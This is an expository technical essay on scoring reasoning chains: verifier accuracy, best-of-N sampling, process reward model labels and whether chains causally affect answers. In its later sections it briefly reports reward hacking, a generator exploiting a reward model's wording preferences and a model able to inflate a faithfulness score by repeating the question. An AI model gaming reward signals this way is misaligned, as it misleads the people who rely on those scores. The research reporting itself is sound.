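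Jhamtani and Clark compared several ways to separate valid chains from invalid ones. They measured AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random valid chain above a random invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5. A BERT classifier trained on the workers' labels reached 0.87, and the search engine's relevance score reached 0.74. A third method rated each chain by how much it raised a trained question-answering model's confidence in the correct answer. An invalid chain can also raise that confidence simply by mentioning the right things, and this method reached only 0.51.

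They also tried to avoid human labels by using QASC's one known valid chain per question as the positive example and chains for wrong answers as negatives, but the results were significantly worse. Adding the wrong-answer chains to the full set of human labels hardly changed the scores. One reason they suggest for the lack of change is that invalid chains for wrong answers may differ from invalid chains for right answers. If so, a final-answer scorer is at a disadvantage, because all its negative examples end in wrong answers.

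Human labels also have weaknesses. Pairs of workers agreed on only 74% of the chains, and a true conclusion can make a poor argument look convincing. Jhamtani and Clark give this example: cells contain nuclei and proteins are in cells, so proteins are in nuclei. People may accept the chain because proteins are found in nuclei. But the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that, because smog contains both ozone and particulates, the particulates are in the ozone.

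### Training a generator on final answers

In the cases so far, the system used the flawed chain to reach its answer. A language model can also settle on an answer first and then write a chain that has little effect on that answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to study whether reinforcement learning on final answers makes this more or less common.

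Causal importance describes how much the model's answer depends on its chain. Yu and colleagues cut the chain off after each token and force the model to answer at once. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after the complete chain of T tokens. Causal importance is the average difference between the two:

(1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where the sum runs over all k from 1 to T, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the first token onwards, the measure is 0, because the chain changed nothing. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.9 for the rest, the divergence is 0.53 (with base-2 logarithms) throughout the first half, and the average is about 0.27.

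Sufficiency measures whether the chain contains enough information to determine an answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Neither measure tests validity, because a chain with a wrong step can still determine an answer.

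Training a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 reasoning tasks improved accuracy overall, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly, without a chain, did about as well. The model had apparently learned to solve those tasks without its written reasoning, so improving that reasoning would not have increased its reward.

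Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Final accuracy also tended to rise with the number of examples.

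The second remedy adds one of the two measures to the reward for a correct answer, and it needs no expert examples. Rewarding either measure generally improved the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its chain, so Yu and colleagues also scored the chains after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained. The extra reward did not reliably help on tasks where the model was almost never right at the start.

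These results matter because a chain scorer uses the chain as evidence about the answer. If the answer did not depend on the chain, a flawless chain is weaker evidence than it appears, and an error in the chain may have no bearing on the answer. ModularQA largely avoids this problem on DROP, where its calculator computes the final answer from numbers found in earlier steps.

### What perturbed questions reveal

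A wrong method that happens to give the right answer often fails when the question changes slightly. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes this in the work of school pupils. To calculate (−8) − (−5), some subtract 5 from 8 and make the result negative. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. Two types of question accounted for 71% of the cases in which a misconception led to a right answer, because a common mistake happened to work for their numbers.

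One of Khot and colleagues' sample chains has a similar weakness. The question is whether Holland's Magazine and Moondance both began in 1996. ModularQA finds the years 1876 and 1996, tests whether they differ, and answers "no" because they do. The answer is right, but if the test compares the two magazines' starting years with each other, it would return "yes" for two magazines that both began in 1995. This mistake doesn't affect the answer to the original question, but changing the dates in the paragraph would expose it.

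Replacing "longer" with "shorter" in the bridge question reverses the correct answer, so a system that always picks the first bridge will get one of the two versions wrong. A system that guesses at random still has a one-in-four chance of getting both right.

Contrast sets are collections of altered questions that test whether a system's success depends on accidental features of the originals. Khot and colleagues used the contrast set for DROP to compare ModularQA with NumNet+V2, a model that gives an answer without showing its steps. ModularQA could handle 239 of the set's 947 questions.

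| System | F1 on ordinary DROP questions | F1 on the contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| ModularQA | 87.9 | 63.3 |
| NumNet+V2 | 91.6 | 56.2 |

NumNet+V2 scored higher than ModularQA on the ordinary questions but 7.1 points lower on the changed questions in the contrast set, which suggests that more of its success came from patterns that no longer held after the changes. ModularQA's explicit steps and calculator probably made it less dependent on such patterns, but did not eliminate that dependence, since its own score was 24.6 points lower on the contrast set. The two sets contain different questions, so some of that drop may be because the contrast set is harder.

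## Wrong chains that score well

When a scorer ranks a chain with a wrong answer highest, the system returns that answer, often with sub-questions that look sensible. Scorers make this mistake for several reasons, some of which matter more as the system samples more chains.

### Thirty failures in ModularQA

Khot and colleagues assigned a cause to each of the 30 DROP failures they examined. The right-hand column below is an inference from the scorer's input, which contains the question, the sub-questions and their answers, but apparently not the source paragraph.

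| Cause of the failure | Questions | Is the fault visible in the scorer's input? |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer rated a correct decomposition too low | 5 | Usually, since the correct chain was available for comparison |
| The chain left out a key part of the question | 3 | Yes |
| The search produced no usable chain, or cut a long sub-question short | 7 | Sometimes, but there was no better chain to choose |
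| The sub-questions were badly formed | 1 | Yes |
| The reading model gave a wrong or partial answer | 4 | Rarely |
| The reading model gave no answer | 2 | Yes, if the chain shows a blank |
| The calculator could not handle the format of a number or date | 4 | Yes |
| Neither module could handle the question | 2 | Perhaps, but no chain could have answered it |
| The question assumed something the paragraph did not state | 2 | No |

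Khot and colleagues write that the key cause of decomposition errors, accounting for 50% of them, was a better score for an incorrect decomposition. The five cases in the first row are only 31% of the 16 decomposition errors, so the 50% figure fits only if the three incomplete chains count as well, which makes eight. Counting them is reasonable, because each incomplete chain outranked everything else in its pool. But the search may never have sampled a complete chain for those questions, as Khot and colleagues add, in which case no scorer could have chosen one. The scorer was therefore responsible for between five and eight of the 30 failures.

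The scorer's input is enough to detect that the Killgrew chain left out Catherine, but not to tell whether the omission matters. If the paragraph mentions only one marriage, the shorter sub-question still gets the right date and the chain is labeled positive. From such labels, a scorer learns how often this kind of omission changes the answer. If it rarely does, a high score is reasonable on average but wrong for the Killgrew chain.

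When Khot and colleagues filtered training examples for the generator, they computed the share of the question's words that a chain never uses. This measure would have caught the omission, but they left it out of the search because a later sub-question can supply a missing word. A chain's score could then fall as the chain grew, and pruning would no longer be safe. Adding the measure only to finished chains, as they did with δ, would have avoided this problem.

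The four calculator failures are also visible. In one, the calculator had to check whether 1683–99 is greater than 1591–92, but it cannot compare ranges of years. A scorer could learn that such steps fail, but this would help only if another chain in the pool had asked for single years.

HotpotQA failures had a different main cause. About 65% came from sub-questions with several answers or a yes/no answer, which neither module could handle. A better scorer would have fixed few of these.

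### The share of accepted chains that are right

Suppose a system accepts every chain that scores above some threshold and returns one of them at random. Let p be the share of the generator's chains that reach the right answer, t the share of right chains that the scorer accepts, and f the share of wrong chains that it accepts. Then a fraction pt of all chains are right and accepted, and (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted chains that are right is

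pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 10% of chains are right (p = 0.1), and the scorer accepts 90% of right chains (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). Out of 100 chains, 10 are right and 90 are wrong, and the scorer accepts nine of each, so half of the accepted chains are right. With 1,000 chains, it accepts 90 of each, so half of the accepted chains are still right.

Acceptance by the scorer multiplies the odds that a chain is right by t/f, which is 9 here. On an easy question with p = 0.5, this raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, so 90% of accepted chains are right. On a hard question with p = 0.01, the same scorer raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:11, so only 8% of accepted chains are right.

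The acceptance rates can also get worse on hard questions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that language models prompted to judge solutions recognised correct ones less often as problems became harder. Gupta and Joshi report that the models in that study rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% on the easiest. If t falls to 0.51 while p and f stay at 0.1, the share of accepted chains that are right drops from 50% to 36%.

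Raising the threshold can help even though it rejects more correct chains. If a stricter threshold gives t = 0.45 and f = 0.01, acceptance multiplies the odds that a chain is correct by 45, and 83% of accepted chains are correct when p = 0.1. But the scorer now accepts 5.4% of chains instead of 18%, so the system needs about 19 samples per accepted chain instead of six. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports this trade-off for an agent that repairs software. With a single attempt, filtering by a verifier cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it discarded correct repairs and there were no other attempts to use instead. The best policy was to use no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

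#### Late acceptances are mostly wrong

A system can also sample one chain at a time and stop when the scorer accepts one. The questions that take many attempts are mostly the hard ones. Suppose that half of the questions have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 as before. Chains accepted on the first attempt are right 75% of the time. By the eleventh attempt, the system has stopped on almost all the easy questions, and chains accepted on that attempt are right 9% of the time.

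In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the consequences for programming tasks. Their verifier was a small set of unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected output. They then used a much larger set of tests to find which of the accepted programs were wrong. The system gained 1 point for a correct program, gained nothing when no program passed, and lost between 0 and 8 points for a wrong program that passed.

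When the calculation penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though it ignored the compute used. For weak models and high penalties, the best number could be zero, meaning the system did better by never answering. In the invented example above, returning a chain accepted on the eleventh attempt is worthwhile only if the benefit of a right answer is nearly ten times the harm of a wrong one.

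Stroebl and colleagues also showed that resampling cannot always make up for a weaker model. If a strong model is right on 90% of single attempts, but only 85% of a weak model's accepted programs are right, the weak model cannot catch up by sampling more. They found several models that could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

### The chains at the top of the range

ModularQA and best-of-N selection use no threshold and return the chain with the best score. As the sample grows, that chain comes from a higher part of the score range, so accuracy depends increasingly on the mix of right and wrong chains among the highest scores.

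Let g_r(y) and g_w(y) be the densities of the score y among right and wrong chains. Among chains with score y, the share that are right is

p g_r(y) / (p g_r(y) + (1 − p) g_w(y)).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that as the number of samples grows, the success rate of best-of-N approaches the limit of this share at the top of the range, if that limit exists.

The next example uses invented numbers for 1,000 chains that answer one question, of which 200 are right.

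| Score | Right chains | Wrong chains | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 700 | 7% |
| High | 148 | 92 | 62% |
| Very high | 2 | 8 | 20% |

By most measures this is a useful scorer, since three quarters of the right chains score high or very high and only an eighth of the wrong ones do. If the system picks a chain from the highest occupied band, breaking ties at random, its success rate depends on the number of samples as follows:

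| Chains sampled | Chance that the chosen chain is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 15 | 55% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 400 | 21% |

Only one chain in a hundred scores very high, and most of these chains are wrong. A sample of 15 contains at least one of them 14% of the time, and a sample of 400 does 98% of the time. With 400 samples, the system does hardly better than with one. Choosing at random from the top two score bands would have given about 60% accuracy for any large sample.

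#### When the curve turns down

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-N as a comparison between the highest score among the right chains and the highest among the wrong ones. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy exactly when a random right chain outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With many samples, the outcome depends instead on which group has more chains at extremely high scores, so a scorer that does well on pairs can still do badly on large pools.

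They work this out for scores that follow normal distributions. Let μ_r and μ_w be the average scores of right and wrong chains, and σ_r and σ_w their standard deviations. If right chains score higher on average but wrong chains vary more, accuracy first rises with the number of samples and then falls towards zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

n* = exp((μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²)).

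Suppose the averages are 1 apart. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000 samples; if they differ by 0.5, it is e², or about seven. A modest difference in spread decides whether a system can use thousands of samples or only a few. The formula is a large-sample approximation that ignores the share of right chains, so seven is only a rough estimate. Also, n* is the crossover point, not the best sample size.

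Decline is not inevitable. If both groups have the same spread and right chains score higher on average, accuracy approaches 100% as the sample grows. It does so more slowly than with a perfect checker. (A score such as ModularQA's is a probability and cannot be normally distributed, but best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so the same analysis can use their log-odds.)

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal curves to the scores of the chains sampled so far, assumes that the curve with the higher average represents the right chains, and stops sampling early if the estimated n* is below the planned number. This assumption is the weak point, because if many wrong chains share one convincing mistake, they may form the curve with the higher average, and the rule would then treat them as right.

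#### Why a small test can miss the problem

A test with few samples gives little information about the highest scores. In the invented example, only ten of the 1,000 labelled chains have very high scores, too few to estimate precisely what share of such chains are right. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar theoretical result about the ROC curve, which plots the share of right chains a scorer accepts against the share of wrong ones as the threshold moves. The accuracy a system can reach with unlimited samples depends on the end of this curve where the scorer accepts almost no wrong chains, and measurements at small sample sizes cannot predict that accuracy. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines the ROC curve with the generator's coverage to calculate how far a given sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

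Pooling results from different problems can also make a scorer look better than it is. In the software-repair data, the verifier ranked a random correct repair above a random incorrect one 79% of the time across all problems, but only 75% of the time when both repairs were for the same problem. Easy problems had higher scores overall, which made correct and incorrect repairs look easier to separate. Best-of-N compares only candidates for the same problem, so 75% is the relevant figure.

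A verifier's highest scores can be reliable on one dataset and poor on another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested a combined score from Weaver, a method that merges the verdicts of many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, choosing the candidate with the highest combined score solved 86% of problems with four candidates and 93% with 64, while selection by language-model judges solved about 81%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the combined score reached about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge.

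### More samples in practice

As predicted, accuracy with OpenAI's 2021 verifier rose with the number of solutions per problem up to 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches are more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The size of the training pools makes this plausible. The verifier was trained on 100 solutions per problem but had to rank up to 3,200. If the generator writes a certain kind of misleading solution once in 3,000 attempts, that kind would appear about 250 times among the roughly 750,000 training solutions, scattered over many different problems. A pool of 3,200 solutions would have about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one. The verifier would therefore have trained on few examples of a kind of solution that a large search finds regularly.

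Cobbe and colleagues found that voting among the top-ranked solutions helps. It reduces the damage from a few wrong solutions with very high scores. In the invented example, the top five of 100 chains would typically include one with a very high score and four with high scores, and two or three of the five would be right. The right answer usually wins because the right chains all agree on it, while the wrong chains may split their votes among several answers. Weighted voting instead adds up the scores of all the chains that give each answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

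Both kinds of voting fail when the wrong chains agree. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that majority voting among Llama-3-8B's solutions to 128 competition maths problems stayed near 43% accuracy no matter how many solutions were counted, even though 10,000 samples included at least one correct solution for 98% of the problems.

Adding verifiers has the same weakness if they make the same mistakes. In the same paper, a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio t/f and the share of accepted answers that were right barely changed. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, a majority of nine verdicts cut the acceptance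 of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

### A scorer meets another generator's mistakes

A scorer trained on one generator's chains learns which patterns in them tend to precede a wrong answer. If developers replace the generator, the mistakes change. The RoBERTa scorer in ModularQA learned from chains in which a small model dropped words such as "Catherine" or wrote badly formed sub-questions. A newer language model would probably make these mistakes less often and more often write a well-formed question about the wrong person or year. The old scorer's training data would have included few such chains.

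Stronger generators' mistakes also appear to be inherently harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models as both generators and verifiers. To make the comparison fair, they used only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution. Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to judge maths solutions without a reference answer, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite these figures as a fall in the rejection rate as the generator grew stronger, but the figures compare two separate generators, and the study did not follow one generator through training.

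They attribute the fall to the kind of mistake each generator makes. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that are visible on the surface. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. A separate language model found fewer surface errors in the solutions of more capable generators. Qwen2.5-72B was not trained on either generator's chains, so unfamiliarity with a training set cannot be the main explanation. A trained scorer would face both unfamiliar chains and less visible errors.

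In the acceptance formula, rejecting 68% of wrong solutions means f = 0.32, and rejecting 17% means f = 0.83. Suppose t is 0.95 in both cases, the weak generator is right half the time, and the strong one 80% of the time. Verification raises the weak generator's accuracy to 75% but the strong one's only to 82%, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 7.

Zhou and colleagues measured a similar effect with GPT-4o as the verifier. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, the gap between Google's 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Over whole datasets, most gaps between weak and strong generators shrank by 30% to 50%. A better verifier did not restore the benefit for strong generators, for which GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter model both added at most about 10 points.

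#### Two meanings of a false positive

Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives from weak models, which is compatible with this result because they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong solutions that a verifier accepts. One share can rise while the other falls. In Stroebl and colleagues' data, as reanalysed in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the basic tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. If the stronger model were right 90% of the time and the weaker one 10%, and all right programs passed, about 3% of the stronger model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 12% of the weaker one's. The stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

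#### When recalibration is enough

For scorers that output a number, the threshold may be part of the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong solutions from the larger model more often than wrong solutions from the smaller one. When the threshold was set separately for each generator, so that 90% of its right solutions passed, only nine of the 19 still favored the larger model's wrong solutions, which is what chance would produce. The larger model's solutions had scored higher whether they were right or wrong.

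An upward shift like this doesn't hurt best-of-N with a single generator, because it leaves the order of the chains unchanged. It could hurt when a pool mixes two generators, since a wrong chain from the stronger one might outscore a correct chain from the weaker one. Recalibration may not be enough for generators that are less alike than two sizes of the same model.

For a scorer trained on final-answer labels, the more thorough remedy is to collect chains from the new generator and train again. This takes relatively little work, because a program can label the new chains using the old reference answers. If the generator is still being trained, the scorer has to be retrained repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that lost accuracy during reinforcement learning because the generator kept changing while the reward model stayed fixed.

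### Scores that depend on surface form

A scorer can also favour a wrong chain because of its wording. If chains that repeat the question's wording usually succeed in the training data, the scorer can learn to treat shared wording as evidence of success. "When did Killgrew marry?" repeats the question almost exactly, so a scorer that relies on shared words would not mark it down.

In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found this pattern in a related kind of verifier. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to decide whether a document supports a claim. On general topics, its most common error was to accept a claim because it shared words with the document, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. One unsupported claim was that a football manager thought his defender should have had a free kick before conceding a penalty. The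 verifier accepted this claim because it matched phrases in the document.

A verifier that relies on matching words can also reject true claims. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a 7-billion-parameter verifier that rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the temperature as 212°F. The training data probably encourages such matching. In the nine datasets they examined, finding a passage that directly matches the claim was by far the most common way to reach the right verdict, and few examples required combining several sentences.

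The importance of this habit varied with the kind of claim. The same small verifier's most common error was excessive caution on scientific claims (41.4% of errors) and faulty arithmetic on claims based on GSM8K problems (43.2%). Surface bias measured on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to surface bias on another.

A scorer's preference for surface form matters more when the scorer supplies the reward in training, because models can learn to exploit its weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report a finding by Tiwari and colleagues that a generator trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when its answers were rephrased. That part of the gain depended on wording, so training had probably favoured wording that scored well. The remaining 57% need not reflect better reasoning either, since a wrong argument can keep its high score when rephrased.

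## Scorers trained on labels for each step

A process reward model scores every step of a chain, so training it requires a label for every step. These labels can come from people, from another language model, or from a sampling procedure that checks only final answers. The source of the labels makes little difference when a system picks among finished chains, but it matters a lot when the system has to find a mistake.

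### Turning step scores into a chain score

The model reads the question and the chain, and after the last token of each step it outputs r_i, its estimated probability that step i is correct. If y_i is 1 for a step labelled correct and 0 for a step labelled wrong, the training loss for a chain with K steps is

−Σ [y_i log r_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − r_i)],

where the sum runs over all K steps. This is the loss of an ordinary chain scorer, applied K times. As before, it pushes each score towards the share of positive labels among steps that look alike to the model, so the meaning of a score depends on how the labels arose.

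Best-of-N needs one number per chain. The usual options are the product of the step scores, the lowest of them, or the last. With invented scores, each option can favour a different chain:

| Chain | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fairly safe steps | 0.90 each | **0.66** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten safe steps | 0.95 each | 0.60 | **0.95** | 0.95 |
| Four steps, one doubtful | 0.99, 0.60, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.60 | **0.99** |

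If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the chance that the whole chain is correct. The product penalises long chains, which is reasonable when extra steps add risk but not when the same argument is split into more steps. Using the minimum score avoids that penalty. The last score is useful only if it reflects the earlier steps.

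### The case for human labels

Lightman and colleagues made the main early case for human step labels. Their annotators rated each step of a GPT-4 model's solutions to competition problems from MATH as good, neutral or bad, stopping at the first bad step. The published dataset, PRM800K, covers about 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, they favoured solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, because labels on these solutions show which mistakes the reward model misses.

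They then had each scorer choose among 1,860 solutions per problem. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. Its lead over both grew with the number of solutions. Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two kinds of reward model on GSM8K, perhaps because grade-school problems take fewer steps.

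The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so the 5.8-point lead can't be attributed to the labels alone. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they used their large process reward model, instead of human annotators, to label the same solutions in different ways. The scorer trained on step labels again did best. An outcome scorer also did better when trained on the large model's judgments of whole solutions than on a program's check of final answers, which suggests that solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning had somewhat harmed training.

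### Labels from eight completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a language model called the completer. To label a step, the completer writes the rest of the solution several times, starting from the end of that step. A program then compares each final answer with the reference answer. If c of the N completions reach the right answer, the step's soft label is c/N. Its hard label is 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

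In an invented problem, a shop has 6 boxes of 4 cups, breaks 5 cups and sells the rest for £3 each. The shop should take in £57, but a subtraction error in one solution gives £54.

| Step | Correct? | Completions that reach 57 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 4 = 24 | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | Correct |
| 24 − 5 = 18 | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct |
| 18 × 3 = 54, so the answer is £54 | No, because it uses the 18 | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | Wrong |

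Two of the completions from the second step corrected the faulty subtraction, so the hard label marks that subtraction as correct and places the first mistake one step too late. The procedure has the same weakness as a final-answer label because it doesn't check the step itself. A completion also counts as a success if it reaches 57 through a second mistake that cancels the first.

On hard problems, a correct step can get a negative label because the completer rarely reaches the right answer from it. If the completer succeeds with probability q from a given step, at least one of eight independent completions succeeds, making the label positive, with probability 1 − (1 − q)^8. A correct step from which the completer succeeds 5% of the time therefore gets a negative label 66% of the time. Wrong steps can still get positive labels, and this happens 57% of the time when the completer recovers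 from the mistake in 10% of its attempts.

Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, 86% of the hard labels were right. Accuracy fell as they added completions, and they attribute the drop to false positives. This follows from the formula, since every extra completion is another chance to recover from a wrong step. Soft labels came closer to the human ones with more completions, but a verifier trained on them was no better than one trained on hard labels.

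For the training set, Wang, Li and colleagues used eight completions per step on about 440,000 solutions, or about 21 million completions if we assume six steps per solution. When choosing among 256 solutions from each of three generators, the resulting scorer beat an outcome reward model by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 on MATH-500. It also beat a scorer trained on PRM800K. They suggest this was because their dataset was four times as large and its solutions were more like those of the tested generators than PRM800K's solutions, which came from GPT-4.

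One of the paper's examples shows both the benefit and the weakness of scoring each step. In a Hungarian exam question about an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18, the outcome model scored a wrong solution higher (0.84) than one with the right answer (0.73). The process model gave several steps of the wrong solution only 0.38. But as printed in the paper, the solution with the right answer gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the common difference. The correct sum is 108 + 15d, so unless this is a misprint, the process model gave a wrong step a score of 0.85.

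In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried to use completions more efficiently. With eight completions, an estimate of a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, while one near 95% has a standard error of about 8. Their method starts with six completions and adds more, up to 32, only where the estimate remains uncertain. They report that a 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on these labels beat the other open models they tried. That result is weak evidence, because the paper lists MATH-500, one of its main tests, as a source of training problems too. More precise estimates would not fix the deeper problem, which is that even a perfect estimate of the chance of recovering from a wrong step does not record that the step is wrong.

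### What happened when the Qwen team compared labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) compared the sources of labels directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They first built a large Monte Carlo dataset, which gave disappointing results. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels and tested each version in two ways.

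The first test was best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven sets of problems. The second was ProcessBench, a collection of expert-annotated solutions by Zheng and colleagues, in which a verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. One of the problems is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), to get cos(−28°). The next step turns this into cos 28°, which is a valid step from a false premise. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because it is hard to judge whether a step like this is correct.

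The ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier locates the error at exactly the right step and the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. It is unrelated to token F1. A verifier scores 0 if it accepts every solution or always flags the first step.

| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
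| Monte Carlo, from Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, from the Qwen team | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A judge model, on the same 860,000 | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

In best-of-8 selection, the scorer trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels came first and the one trained on human labels came third. The differences were small, and none of the four scorers beat majority voting, which reached 66.2%. But on ProcessBench, the scorer trained on human labels led by 16.4 points.

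Only the second and third rows use labels for the same solutions. On those solutions, replacing Monte Carlo labels with verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model, raised the ProcessBench F1 by 6.4 points. The human labels cover different solutions, so part of their lead may come from the solutions rather than the labels. Their lead was largest on the two olympiad sets, but harder training problems don't explain it, because the annotators labelled only MATH solutions.

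On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four ProcessBench sets, the scorer trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels located 12.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 45.6% of the error-free solutions. When trained on the judge's labels, it located 22.3% of the errors and wrongly flagged only 4.6% of the error-free solutions. The likely cause is the second kind of labelling error. On olympiad problems, all eight completions often fail even after a correct step, so the scorer learns to treat difficulty as a sign of error.

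#### Right answers with faulty steps

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. These are the hardest test for labels that depend on final answers. Zhang and colleagues report how often each 7-billion-parameter scorer found the error, averaged over the four sets of problems. One set has only seven of these solutions, so the table also gives the share of all 521 in which each scorer found the error, calculated from the same results.

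| Training labels | Errors found, average of four sets | Errors found, all 521 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Human labels | 38.2% | 33% |
| Monte Carlo labels that a judge model confirmed | 53.9% | 56% |

The first scorer missed nearly all of these errors. It was trained on labels that marked a step as good if the solution could still reach the right answer, and these solutions did reach it.

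The last row is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model the team released. Zhang and colleagues built its training data with a procedure they call consensus filtering. They looked for the first error in each solution in two ways, using Monte Carlo completions and having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check the solution paragraph by paragraph. They kept the solution only if the two results agreed.

The released model's training data also came from a much larger pool, about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each, so the filter was not the only improvement. A fairer test applied the filter to the 860,000 solutions in the earlier comparison and kept about 40% of them. The scorer trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from the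 judge, and requiring agreement with the completions mainly reduces the amount of data needed.

However, the released model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.2 when prompted to check the solutions directly. A version of the released model with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3.

### Why choosing by final answer hides the difference

Best-of-N counts a scorer's choice as correct whenever the chosen chain ends in the right answer. Suppose a pool contains two solutions for the area of a circle of radius 2. One uses the circumference formula and gets 4π, the right answer. The other uses the area formula but computes 2² as 2 and gets 2π. A verifier that detects the wrong formula but not the arithmetic error chooses 2π and is marked wrong. A scorer that detects neither error but favors 4π as the more familiar answer is marked right. Better detection of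 faulty steps can therefore lower the best-of-N result. This happens more often on hard problems, where more of the right answers come from chains with faulty steps.

In best-of-8 selection, the study's 72-billion-parameter process reward model solved 69.3% of problems, and an outcome reward model of the same size solved 68.9%. The two models scored 78.3 and 38.9 on ProcessBench, a large difference that best-of-8 selection did not show. Someone who only wants more right answers has little reason to prefer the process model. With 64 solutions per problem, the outcome model was slightly ahead, at 60.5% against 59.2%.

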